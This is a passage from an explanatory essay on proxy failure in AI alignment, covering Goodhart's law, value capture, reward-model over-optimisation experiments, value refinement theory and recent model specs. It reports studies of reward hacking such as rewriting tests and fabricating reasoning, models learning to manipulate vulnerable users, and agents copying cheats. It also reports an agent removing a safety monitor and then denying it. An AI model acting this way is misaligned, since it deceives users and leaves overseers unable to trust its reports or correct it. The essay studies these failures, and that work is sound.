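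The foresters' mistake was partly to use timber as a subset proxy and partly to plan over too short a time. Even someone who cared only about timber would have had a reason to protect the soil if they were planning for two centuries. A longer time horizon would still not have protected what the forest meant to the people living near it, which Schmer-Galunder thinks may matter even more.

She also cites the physicist Norman Campbell's view that genuine measurement requires quantities that can be added together, which is true of length but not of beauty. This is too strict as a test of usefulness. Thermometers are useful even though temperatures don't add up in this way, since combining two cups of water at 40 degrees does not make water at 80 degrees.

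### When a rough measure is better than none

The natural reply to all these objections is that people have to decide somehow, and a rough measure may be better than none. A forester who refuses to count timber still has to choose which trees to cut. Schmer-Galunder herself accepts that the price of timber is a meaningful measure for someone selling wood, and she welcomes proposals to extend economic accounts to natural and social capital. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise say that inferring preferences from choices is often an acceptable approximation.

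*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how to use a rough measure well. Suppose someone wants to be healthy in a sense that is hard to put into words, which includes feeling at ease in their body and moving without awkwardness. That is difficult to act on in a busy day, so they aim for a number of steps. After a few months they ask whether they feel better, and then keep, change or drop the target. The step count guides their daily decisions, but they use their fuller idea of health to decide whether to keep using it.

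This defence works as long as someone still has the fuller idea and consults it. It also works better for measures that people can drop after a few months than for measures whose damage takes generations to appear.

### Values that change to fit the measure

Nguyen defines value capture as what happens when someone with rich or still-developing values meets a simplified version of them, often a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions. For example, a relative of his went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends skipped the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goals.

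His larger example comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be, because schools had different missions. Afterwards, most applicants seemed to want the highest-ranked school that would take them. Some of this was a sensible response to employers, who also look at rankings. The United Nations' Human Development Index is a clearer case because no money or penalty depended on it. Its creators prominently warned that it was a gross oversimplification, but governments still became intensely concerned with their position.

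Capture can also happen without people noticing. An academic may still say they value truth and understanding while judging each of their papers by its citation count.

People often choose value capture for the motivation, and Nguyen does not think it is always wrong. He argues that its drawback is that the adopted values fit the person poorly. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He flourished once he began looking for elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as he could. People adjust their values in this way by noticing what absorbs or bores them. Institutions design metrics to be easy to count and compare, and people who adopt a metric unchanged no longer adjust their values to suit themselves.

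Goodhart's law describes a measure that stops tracking a value. In value capture, people's values shift towards the measure, which makes the problem harder to detect. A system that inferred the two friends' values during their holiday would find that they cared a great deal about steps, and its step-count proxy would look more accurate than before.

### Preferences that a system can influence

An AI system can cause such changes itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a model in which a person's evaluation of events depends on their current state of mind, which the system's actions can alter.

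In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he dislikes this and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing 100. Over three rounds the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he feels it at the time, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three rounds ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning pursue roughly this objective, with clicks as the measure of satisfaction.

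Sticking to Bob's original preferences is safer in this case. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and would draw him back if he began to doubt the theories. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Learning his preferences again later might not help, because by then he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

A system that optimises for someone's original preferences can also change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate it if he lived as one. A system that optimised for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

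Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count, and find a weakness in each.

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's view at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| The person's view at the start | Can lock in early views, or make the person miserable |
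| The views the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on those views |
| The view at each moment, without altering how views develop | May permit almost nothing except inaction |
| The view at each moment, with no regard for the future | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One view chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
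| Every view the person could come to hold, each of which must prefer the system to inaction | May permit only inaction |

They suggest that standard training from human feedback resembles the second objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. A model can then get higher ratings by persuading or flattering the people who judge it.

Even with a perfect account of someone's wants, an AI system would still have an incentive to interfere with their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people pursue their own wants imperfectly. A system designed to satisfy those wants would therefore do better by taking over the person's decisions, unless its goal also gave weight to people deciding for themselves.

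The mathematics alone cannot determine which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues show that the same numbers as in Bob's case can describe influence that seems welcome, as when someone dreads exercise until a coach gets them started and is then glad of it. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing without a theory of which wants should count. That comparison may not hold for an AI system trained on millions of conversations scored by user satisfaction, since friends do not usually learn to help that way.

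## What over-optimisation looks like in trained AI systems

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need both the proxy score that a system trains on and a better measure of how good its outputs are. Human judgements are expensive, so many experiments use a large AI model's judgements instead.

### The true score rises and then falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI ran the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT as the truth. They used this "gold" model to choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons and optimised a language model against each proxy.

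The researchers optimised for the proxy score in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original model's, so that d measures how far optimisation has moved the model. The gain in gold score, R, closely followed these curves:

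Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how soon the gain runs out. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers per prompt and fall to 1.16 with 60,000. The best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at twice the distance at which it peaks, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 2.7 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, then found that it also held for results up to 60,000.

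Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score held up for longer. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The researchers tried only two sizes of language model, both small by current standards. The larger one gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller one's. They had expected the larger model to over-optimise sooner.

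As in Garrabrant's example, normally distributed noise alone would not have made the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. The language model optimised its goal successfully, so the fault was in the goal.

Because it relies on a gold model, the experiment also cannot detect a gap between what labellers choose and what people want, as when a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. It would also miss any blind spots the gold and proxy models share. The language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so the researchers warn against extending their curves to systems that could.

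### How often the true score falls

The rise and fall is only one possible pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so choosing the highest score does no harm.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) counted how often the pattern appears in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. They drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in varying proportions to make proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

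Their explanation is geometric. They represent each policy as a point in space whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and a reward function corresponds to a direction in that space.

Optimising a proxy is like walking in a fenced field where true reward increases to the north and the proxy to the north-east. Walking north-east raises both. If the walker then reaches a fence that runs two steps east for every step south, following it still raises the proxy, because the steps east outweigh the step south, but lowers the true reward. An optimiser does the same when it reaches a face of the solid.

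This is less likely when the two directions are close together. It becomes more likely as optimisation continues, because each new face forces another turn. The optimiser in these experiments solved for the proxy almost exactly, so the failures again came from the goal. The 19.3% rate applies to randomly drawn rewards in tiny worlds, and could be higher or lower for carefully designed proxies.

### More data and fresh labels

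*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used Gao's design with newer models, including a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It measured how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak grew roughly in line with √(log M). The best of many random draws from a normal distribution improves at the same slow rate as the number of draws grows, and in the paper's model, extra comparisons in effect let the trainer choose among more draws. If the formula held, another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would raise the peak by only about three quarters as much as the first did. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns.

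New labels can also be collected on the model's answers as it changes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model for four rounds. In each round, a gold model compared the latest model's answers, and they trained a new proxy on the comparisons. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. The best results came from keeping all the earlier comparisons and restarting the language model from its original state each round.

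Gao and colleagues had also predicted diminishing returns from more rounds. Under simplifying assumptions, their formula implies that splitting the same distance into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. In Wolf's experiments, improvements levelled off after three rounds and a little over-optimisation remained after four. When training continued from an over-optimised model instead of restarting, the model often failed to recover.

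Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on preference data, but over-optimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements as the truth, found that the same kind of curve fits.

### Reward hacking in large models

A falling gold score doesn't show what a model is doing wrong. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the forms it takes. A model may pad its answers because its reward model gives longer answers higher scores. It may guess an answer and invent reasoning to go with it, because the reward depends only on the answer. It may exploit an AI judge's biases or, when working as an agent with file access, rewrite the tests it is scored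 on.

The survey attributes all of these cases to compression. A reward reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce. This hypothesis is a useful way to organise the cases. If it is right, hacking should get worse as models become more capable, but Gao's comparison of two model sizes did not show this.

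*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model trained with it apologised more and more, until training collapsed. The language model had learned what it was rewarded for, so the remedy was to improve the reward model.

Wang and colleagues list "goal misgeneralization" among the terms closely related to reward hacking, but Shah's agent followed the wrong bot even though its reward was correct, so a better reward would not have fixed it. Some cases involve both problems. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) studied agents that can see a proxy for their reward, such as a bank balance or a performance dashboard. Reinforcement learning produced a policy that chased the displayed payoff to the detriment of the real task. The payoff was a faulty goal, and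 the policy also chased it in kinds of task that the researchers had left out of training.

### When a faulty reward does little harm

The automatic checks that developers use for tasks such as programming can also be wrong. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, deliberately corrupted such checks. Their model wrote a group of programs for each problem, and with a set probability they reversed every test result for the whole group. They then scored the trained model with the correct tests.

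With no corruption, the model scored 0.890 out of 1. Its average score was within 0.01 of that at every tested corruption rate up to 20%, and about 0.02 below it at 30%. The experiment used only 90 test problems and a few runs at each rate, so the real losses could be somewhat larger.

The training method explains why the damage was small. It compares each program with the others in its group and makes the better ones more likely. Reversing a group's results reverses the comparison, so if this happens to a fraction p of groups, the average update to the model is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At 20%, the update is 60% as strong but still in the right direction. The reversals don't consistently reward any particular kind of wrong program, so they give the model no pattern to exploit.

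Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with an AI judge that predicted whether each program would pass. When the judge had 4 billion parameters, the scores it gave kept rising, while the score on the correct tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. When the judge had 30 billion parameters, the score on the correct tests peaked at 0.871 and barely fell afterwards. They ran each judge only once, and the two differed in several ways, but the smaller judge's results look like over-optimisation.

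Errors in real tests are usually persistent, because a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared two ways of rewarding a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks. One used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred extra tests per task.

After 400 training steps, the model trained on the original tests was only 0.20 percentage points behind on new tasks, and Zhang's analysis showed that a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely. The gap was small even though the original tests were flawed. Nearly half of the programs that passed them but failed the extra tests were actually wrong.

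Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the model already made and did not teach it to exploit the tests. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward was already at its long-run level in the first training steps, and the untrained model produced the same wrong outputs. Two other small models gave similar results, but a larger model, or one trained for much longer, might find errors that these did not.

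Lambert, by contrast, calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in training from human feedback, because the reward is itself a learned model. But *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports no reward hacking against a reward model trained to be cautious, even without a constraint keeping the language model close to its original behaviour. Lambert is right that a learned reward will contain errors but, as in Gans's example, those errors do harm only if they favour bad outputs that training reaches.

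### Training on users' approval

An AI company could also train its language models on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up after a conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when that earned better feedback.

This happened even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to recognise those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A developer who tested such a model on 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of picking no vulnerable users, and the model would then look safe.

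The researchers tried adding safety training and filtering out bad conversations with other AI models. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The models pursued their goal well, but the goal was faulty because winning users' approval is not the same as making them better off. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would with real people.

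### Cheating that spreads between agents

Many AI agents now work in teams and build on each other's results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads among such agents, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

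In most of the experiments, the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The table gives results for that model from several of them.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agents' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

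In the first round of one experiment, 33% of agents cheated even though the shared record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence.

Agents may have treated acceptance as permission to cheat. The "accepted" or "rejected" label made a difference even when the code was identical, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. But a teammate's cheat also showed them how to pass the test, which would explain why many agents copied cheats even when they were labelled as rejected.

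Cheating did not always carry over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39% and 32%. Vaid also planted one cheat in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but on the second problem none did.

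Warnings from honest agents worked best early. In one experiment, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. Once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so which models cheat more may depend on the setting.

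These experiments involved no training, so they did not increase optimisation pressure. The faulty test was a bad proxy, but the instructions stated the intended goal correctly. Most agents that saw an accepted cheat did not copy it. Fixing the test would remove this opportunity to cheat but would not make the agents more likely to obey the rule elsewhere.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so they don't show how often cheating starts in ordinary use. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case where cheating started without a planted example. The agents were trying to prove mathematical conjectures, and one found it could make an unproven statement trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The platform put accepted proofs into a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones.

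It is unclear how much of the cheating in such incidents comes from imitation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that, in one case, agents were unlikely to find the message board where others shared exploits unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Which failures people notice

Researchers could catch the failures in all these studies because they could compare the proxy with something better, such as a gold model, a hundred extra tests or an explicit rule. Without that, the training data may not reveal the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that, for a fixed but imperfect checker, even the complete record of training does not help detect the wrong answers that the checker accepts; someone has to check some of the answers another way.

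Developers can patch a failure once they notice it, for example by retraining a reward model that scores apologies too highly or by repairing a test. Most known failures can be patched this way, partly because failures that nobody notices do not get into papers. The published cases therefore cannot show how common or serious the unnoticed ones are. They also provide little evidence about mistakes that people could not reverse after finding them.

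Most of the proxies in these experiments stood for success at a task or for someone's approval. Programmers can usually agree on whether a program works, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a society's future is good. The experiments are strong evidence that optimising a proxy can worsen what it stands for, but they do not measure how much people would lose if a system optimised a proxy for human values as a whole.

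## Whether values must be understood before they are optimised

A designer who is unsure what people value could work that out before optimising anything, or start optimising and learn along the way. A formal argument supports working it out first. Critics reply that even well-understood values are the wrong thing to maximise, that language models already understand values well enough, or that systems can follow instructions and accept correction while people work out the rest.

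### Refining before maximising

Decision theorists have known since 1967 that, under fairly broad conditions, free evidence about the world cannot lower a rational person's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a similar result about learning one's own values.

In the main example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange in the wild. Each thinks they can either divide the orange or fight for all of it and risk getting nothing, so any gain for one looks like a loss for the other. Then they talk about what "dividing the orange" could mean. The arborist mainly wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind, to flavour pastries. If each takes the part they want, both do better than they expected to from an ordinary split.

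Both of them refined their values by drawing finer distinctions among their options and finding out how they valued each one, without changing their minds about what they wanted. London and Mohseni study only this kind of value refinement, in which people become more precise about commitments they already have, and exclude experiences that transform a person's preferences.

In their model, a person currently values an act A at U₀(A). Refining the act splits it into two versions, which the person will value at u₁ and u₂ after thinking about them. Let q be the probability that someone who does A without refining it ends up with the version worth u₁. London and Mohseni assume that

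U₀(A) = the expected value of q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂.

Under London and Mohseni's refinement reflection principle, a person's present valuation of an act equals the valuation they expect to have after more careful thought. For example, someone who expects to think less of a plan after considering it further should already think less of it now. London and Mohseni also assume that the person sees some chance that the two versions differ in value.

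They prove that refining the best available act then has a strictly positive expected value, as long as refining it uses up nothing of value. Without refinement, the person gets the weighted average of the values of the act's two versions, but refinement lets them pick the better version. The higher of two different values is always larger than their weighted average when both have some weight.

Suppose an act has two versions and is worth 6 before the person thinks about which is better. There is an even chance that thinking will show both versions to be worth 6, and an even chance that it will show one to be worth 10 and the other 2. If the person would otherwise have been equally likely to end up with either version, the average is 6 in both cases, as the reflection principle requires. But someone who refines the act first can choose the better version, which gives them 10 half of the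 time and 6 the other half. Their average is 8, so refining is worth 2.

Distinguishing between versions of an act brings a gain only if the person can choose which one happens. Someone considering a job might distinguish working for a kind manager from working for a harsh one, but this does not give them a better option if they cannot choose the manager. One of the versions must also have a chance of being better than every other available act. If another act is already worth 12, finding a version worth 10 does not change the best choice.

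### When to stop refining

Thinking takes time and effort, so London and Mohseni add a fixed cost for each refinement. They also assume that the expected gains keep shrinking towards zero. The best policy is then to keep refining as long as the next refinement's expected gain is at least its cost. The table applies this to gains of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, with a cost of 0.4 per refinement.

| Refinement | Expected gain | Gain minus cost | Total so far |
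|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 2.15 |

The person should refine three times and then act. If each refinement cost more than 2, they should act at once.

This rule can go wrong if the gains do not shrink steadily. If the first refinement were worth 0.3 and the second 2, the two together would bring 2.3 for a cost of 0.8. But someone who compared only the next gain with its cost would never start. Reflection on values may sometimes work like this, with a long unproductive stretch before a useful idea. London and Mohseni leave costs that vary unpredictably for later work.

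### Conflicts that refinement can resolve

Refinement can also help when someone's own values conflict. For example, honesty and compassion can conflict when a friend has written a bad novel. Telling the friend is more honest, but saying nothing seems kinder. However, telling the friend could mean announcing at a dinner party that the novel is bad, or explaining its problems in private and offering to help fix them. The private conversation may be both kinder and more honest than silence.

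An option that is best by every value is best however someone weighs those values. Choosing it therefore doesn't require knowing the weights, which a trade-off proxy fails by getting wrong. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has some chance of revealing such an option, provided that the person's beliefs don't rule one out. The chance may be small, and refinement may only produce more options that conflict in the same way.

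London and Mohseni prove a stronger result for two people bargaining over how to divide something. Both can expect to gain if there is any chance that they weigh the parts differently, and the expected gain grows as their wants diverge. Suppose the arborist puts 80% of the orange's value on the seeds and 20% on the rind, while the baker does the reverse. If half of each part is worth half as much as all of it, cutting everything in half gives each person 50% of the value they place on the whole orange. Giving all the seeds to the arborist and all the rind to the baker gives each 80%. If the arborist cared only about the seeds and the baker only about the rind, each would get 100%.

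In some games, learning more facts can hurt a player, because the other players may react to it. London and Mohseni show that refining values can help even in zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If either player refines one of their acts, their expected total payoff rises, assuming the two reach the equilibrium with the highest total. One player could still end up worse off, because the result concerns only the total. The proof also assumes that the changes in the two players' payoffs do not tend to go in opposite directions, which is a stricter condition than the theorem states. The result does not apply to chess or poker, because their rules keep the game zero-sum.

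### When refining first can fail

In these theorems, whatever a person concludes after reflection counts as what they value, so reflection cannot be mistaken. Suppose that in the earlier example, where one version is worth 10 and the other 2, the person confuses them with probability p. Refining first is then worth 8 − 4p on average, compared with 6 for acting at once. If they confuse the versions a quarter of the time, they lose half the gain from refining. If they do so more than half the time, refining first is worse than acting at once.

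Reflection can also change people in ways they have good reason to distrust beforehand. In the conspiracy theory example, Bob could predict that after seeing a few, he would want more of what he now dislikes. His present valuation differs from the one he expects to have later, so the reflection principle fails. It would be strange to conclude that he should adopt the later valuation now.

A rival may act while someone is still thinking. If the opportunity is worth nothing once the rival has taken it, refining first is worth 8 multiplied by the chance that the opportunity is still there. Refining first is then better than acting at once only if the rival's chance of getting there first is below 25%. If the rival's success would instead cause a loss of 10, that chance has to be below about 11%. The stopping rule uses a fixed cost, so it does not cover a risk that grows the longer someone waits.

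The benefit of refining values first also depends on whether people can change course later. The arborist and the baker could cut the orange in half, discover their different interests the next day, and swap seeds for rind. They would lose nothing by acting first, unless the baker had already used the rind. The argument for understanding values first is therefore strongest for choices that nobody can undo.

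The theorems apply least well when one agent acts on someone else's values. Suppose people value two versions of an act at 10 and 2, but an AI system's proxy scores them the other way round. If the system does not distinguish the versions, people get 6 on average. If it does, it chooses the one worth 2 to people, so its score rises, as the theorem predicts, while people get less. When a system's goal is faulty, drawing finer distinctions adds optimisation pressure because the system can search more thoroughly for options that score well. London and Mohseni's argument therefore supports people refining their values, or checking any refinement that a system does for them, but it does not show that a system will improve a bad goal by thinking harder about how to achieve it.

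### The case against maximising values at all

London and Mohseni want people to refine their values and then maximise them. Schmer-Galunder would object to maximising values even if they had been refined perfectly. She thinks debates about alignment rarely examine the assumption that values become suitable targets for optimisation once they are defined precisely enough. In her view, values emerge from what people do together, and a system that optimises for them may destroy the practices that give them meaning.

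Friendship may be an example. Suppose a system knew exactly how much each person valued friendship, and arranged everyone's meetings, favours and jokes to produce as much of it as possible. People value a friend partly because the friend chose them without anyone arranging it, and the system would remove this. A related problem is that people who pursue pleasure directly often fail to get it, an old observation that London and Mohseni mention, though as a reason to keep revising one's goals.

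Schmer-Galunder's example of German forestry gives her less support here, because the foresters maximised timber, a crude target. She draws the wider lesson that optimising for a simple measure removes variety that looks like noise but keeps a system healthy. She compares the planted forests to AI models that researchers trained repeatedly on AI-generated text, which gradually lost the variety of the original data. She adds that diversified investments survive volatile markets better. These are good reasons to value variety, but they do not show that precise goals are bad targets, because a precise goal could include variety or the resilience it brings.

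The same reply works for almost any objection of this kind because, as Neth points out, a true utility function can include fairness, justice or any other concern. If people want friendships that nobody arranged, the function can give arranged friendships a low score. If they want parts of life that nobody optimises, the function can count those as good, and a system that maximised it would leave them alone. Schmer-Galunder would then have found something the goal should include, but maximising the complete goal would still be right.

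Neth accepts that such a function could represent people's values but argues that nobody could use it. He says that a utility function broad enough to be a plausible measure of value covers too much of the world for anyone to write it down and make decisions with it. A narrow function, such as the amount of money someone has, is easy to use but leads to proxy failure. A broad function can therefore describe what people want, which answers Schmer-Galunder's objection, but anyone who tries to act on it will have to replace it with a simpler one, and then her objection applies again.

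Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they were maximising some utility function. One axiom is that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Neth considers whether people could obey these axioms without ever writing the function down, but argues that the axioms give very little guidance, because an AI system could satisfy all of them and still kill everyone. Requiring the system to learn people's preferences as well does not help much, since under suitable assumptions that is equivalent to learning their utility function.

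He concludes that making decisions by maximising any function, including through cost-benefit analysis or the metrics of effective altruism, is often self-defeating in the long run, though he also says that pursuing a proxy can improve things for a while. A person can judge outcomes by a standard too complicated to calculate and still choose by simple rules, as people do when they keep promises. So the argument supports limits on maximising more than it supports giving up measurement and improvement. Schmer-Galunder's proposals include protecting what resists optimisation and giving communities more authority over how others interpret their values. Somebody would still have to decide what deserves protection, which also requires some understanding of values.

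Neth's dilemma also has a gap, because a machine may be able to learn a function that is too complicated to write down. For example, neural networks recognise faces very well, although nobody can write out the rules for doing so.

### Whether language models already know what people value

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had largely filled this gap. GPT-4 could judge about as well as most people whether an ordinary outcome was good or bad, and anyone could ask it in plain English. Earlier writers on alignment had presented specifying human values as a major obstacle, so Barnett thought people who had relied on that argument should become more optimistic.

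Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a capable AI system to understand human values. He said the hard part was getting those values into the system's preferences, rather than just its predictions. A con artist, for example, may understand very well what the victim cares about and use that understanding to steal.

This reply is correct about con artists, but it does not fully answer Barnett, whose argument does not require the model to care about anything. If people can consult a model that evaluates outcomes well, they have a usable description of their values, and they could train another system to act in ways the model rates highly. Earlier researchers had no such description, and designers no longer have to list every feature of a good outcome by hand.

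The model's judgement would then be a proxy, and a system could over-optimise it. This seems to have happened with the smaller of Plesner and colleagues' two AI judges, while the larger one held up better. Likewise, a model that understands values better should allow more optimisation before things go wrong. But people could not test a future, as they can test a program, to find out when that point had passed.

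Agreement on ordinary cases is also weak evidence of agreement on difficult ones. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's description of how its models should behave have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do when a decision is hard. A test of moral knowledge made up of such examples would not show whether a model knows what to do in hard cases.

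London and Mohseni's work also implies that a model trained on what people say will learn only the values they have expressed so far. If someone had asked the arborist and the baker how to share the orange before they talked, both might have answered "equally", and a model that predicted this answer perfectly would have cut the orange in half. When people have not yet worked out what they want, the data may not contain an answer for a model to learn.

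Recent evidence suggests that systems often do not act on what they know. In one of Vaid's experiments, nearly all the agents broke a plain rule against cheating after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on users' approval learned to identify vulnerable users and used this knowledge to manipulate them. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and later denied doing so. The denial may indicate that the agent could tell the removal was unwelcome, although systems also misreport their actions by mistake.

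None of these cases involved obscure moral questions. Constantin reports that OpenAI also admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" its guidance, even though the guidance is public and written in ordinary language. But one of the models Vaid tested, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, so some training methods evidently produce systems that act on an instruction they have understood, at least in that setting.

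Barnett was right that describing everyday values has become much easier, which weakens one reason for studying values before building anything. Developers still have to get systems to act on those values, and people still have to work out the cases they are undecided about.

### Following intent and leaving values for later

Another approach is to build systems that do what their users want and accept correction, and to leave the larger questions about value to people. A good personal assistant works roughly like this, and doesn't need a theory of ethics or even a complete account of what their employer cares about. If a plan might surprise the employer, the assistant describes it and asks first. If the employer says the assistant has misunderstood, the assistant does something else.

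Developers now publish documents that set out the values their models should follow. The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to intent "the foundation of this approach". But OpenAI sets boundaries within which developers direct their applications, and users direct the model's work within both sets of constraints. Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict, so naming one as the foundation does not settle every case.

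In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that a model which follows instructions only literally, or tries only to win immediate approval, will fail in cases that its users did not anticipate. OpenAI also rejects a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it replaces the user's judgement with its own. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to send an angry email and might regret it. The model can point this out and help the user think, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

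This is close to what London and Mohseni recommend. "Send the email" splits into sending it tonight and sending a calmer version tomorrow. The model helps refine the options, and the user chooses between them according to their own values. This approach also addresses the worry that a system with a perfect account of someone's wants would do better by taking over their decisions, since OpenAI wants its models to leave those decisions with the user even when the models could predict them.

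The October version also requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, to make their actions easy to follow, and to report signs that they are misaligned. These requirements matter more to this approach than any single rule about intent, because leaving values to be specified later is safe only if people can still change the system once they understand those values better.

Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its models on 14 September 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is 37 pages long, focuses on human control, and will guide the development of models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). THE Journal,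 a trade publication, reported the same month that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, so a model should fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

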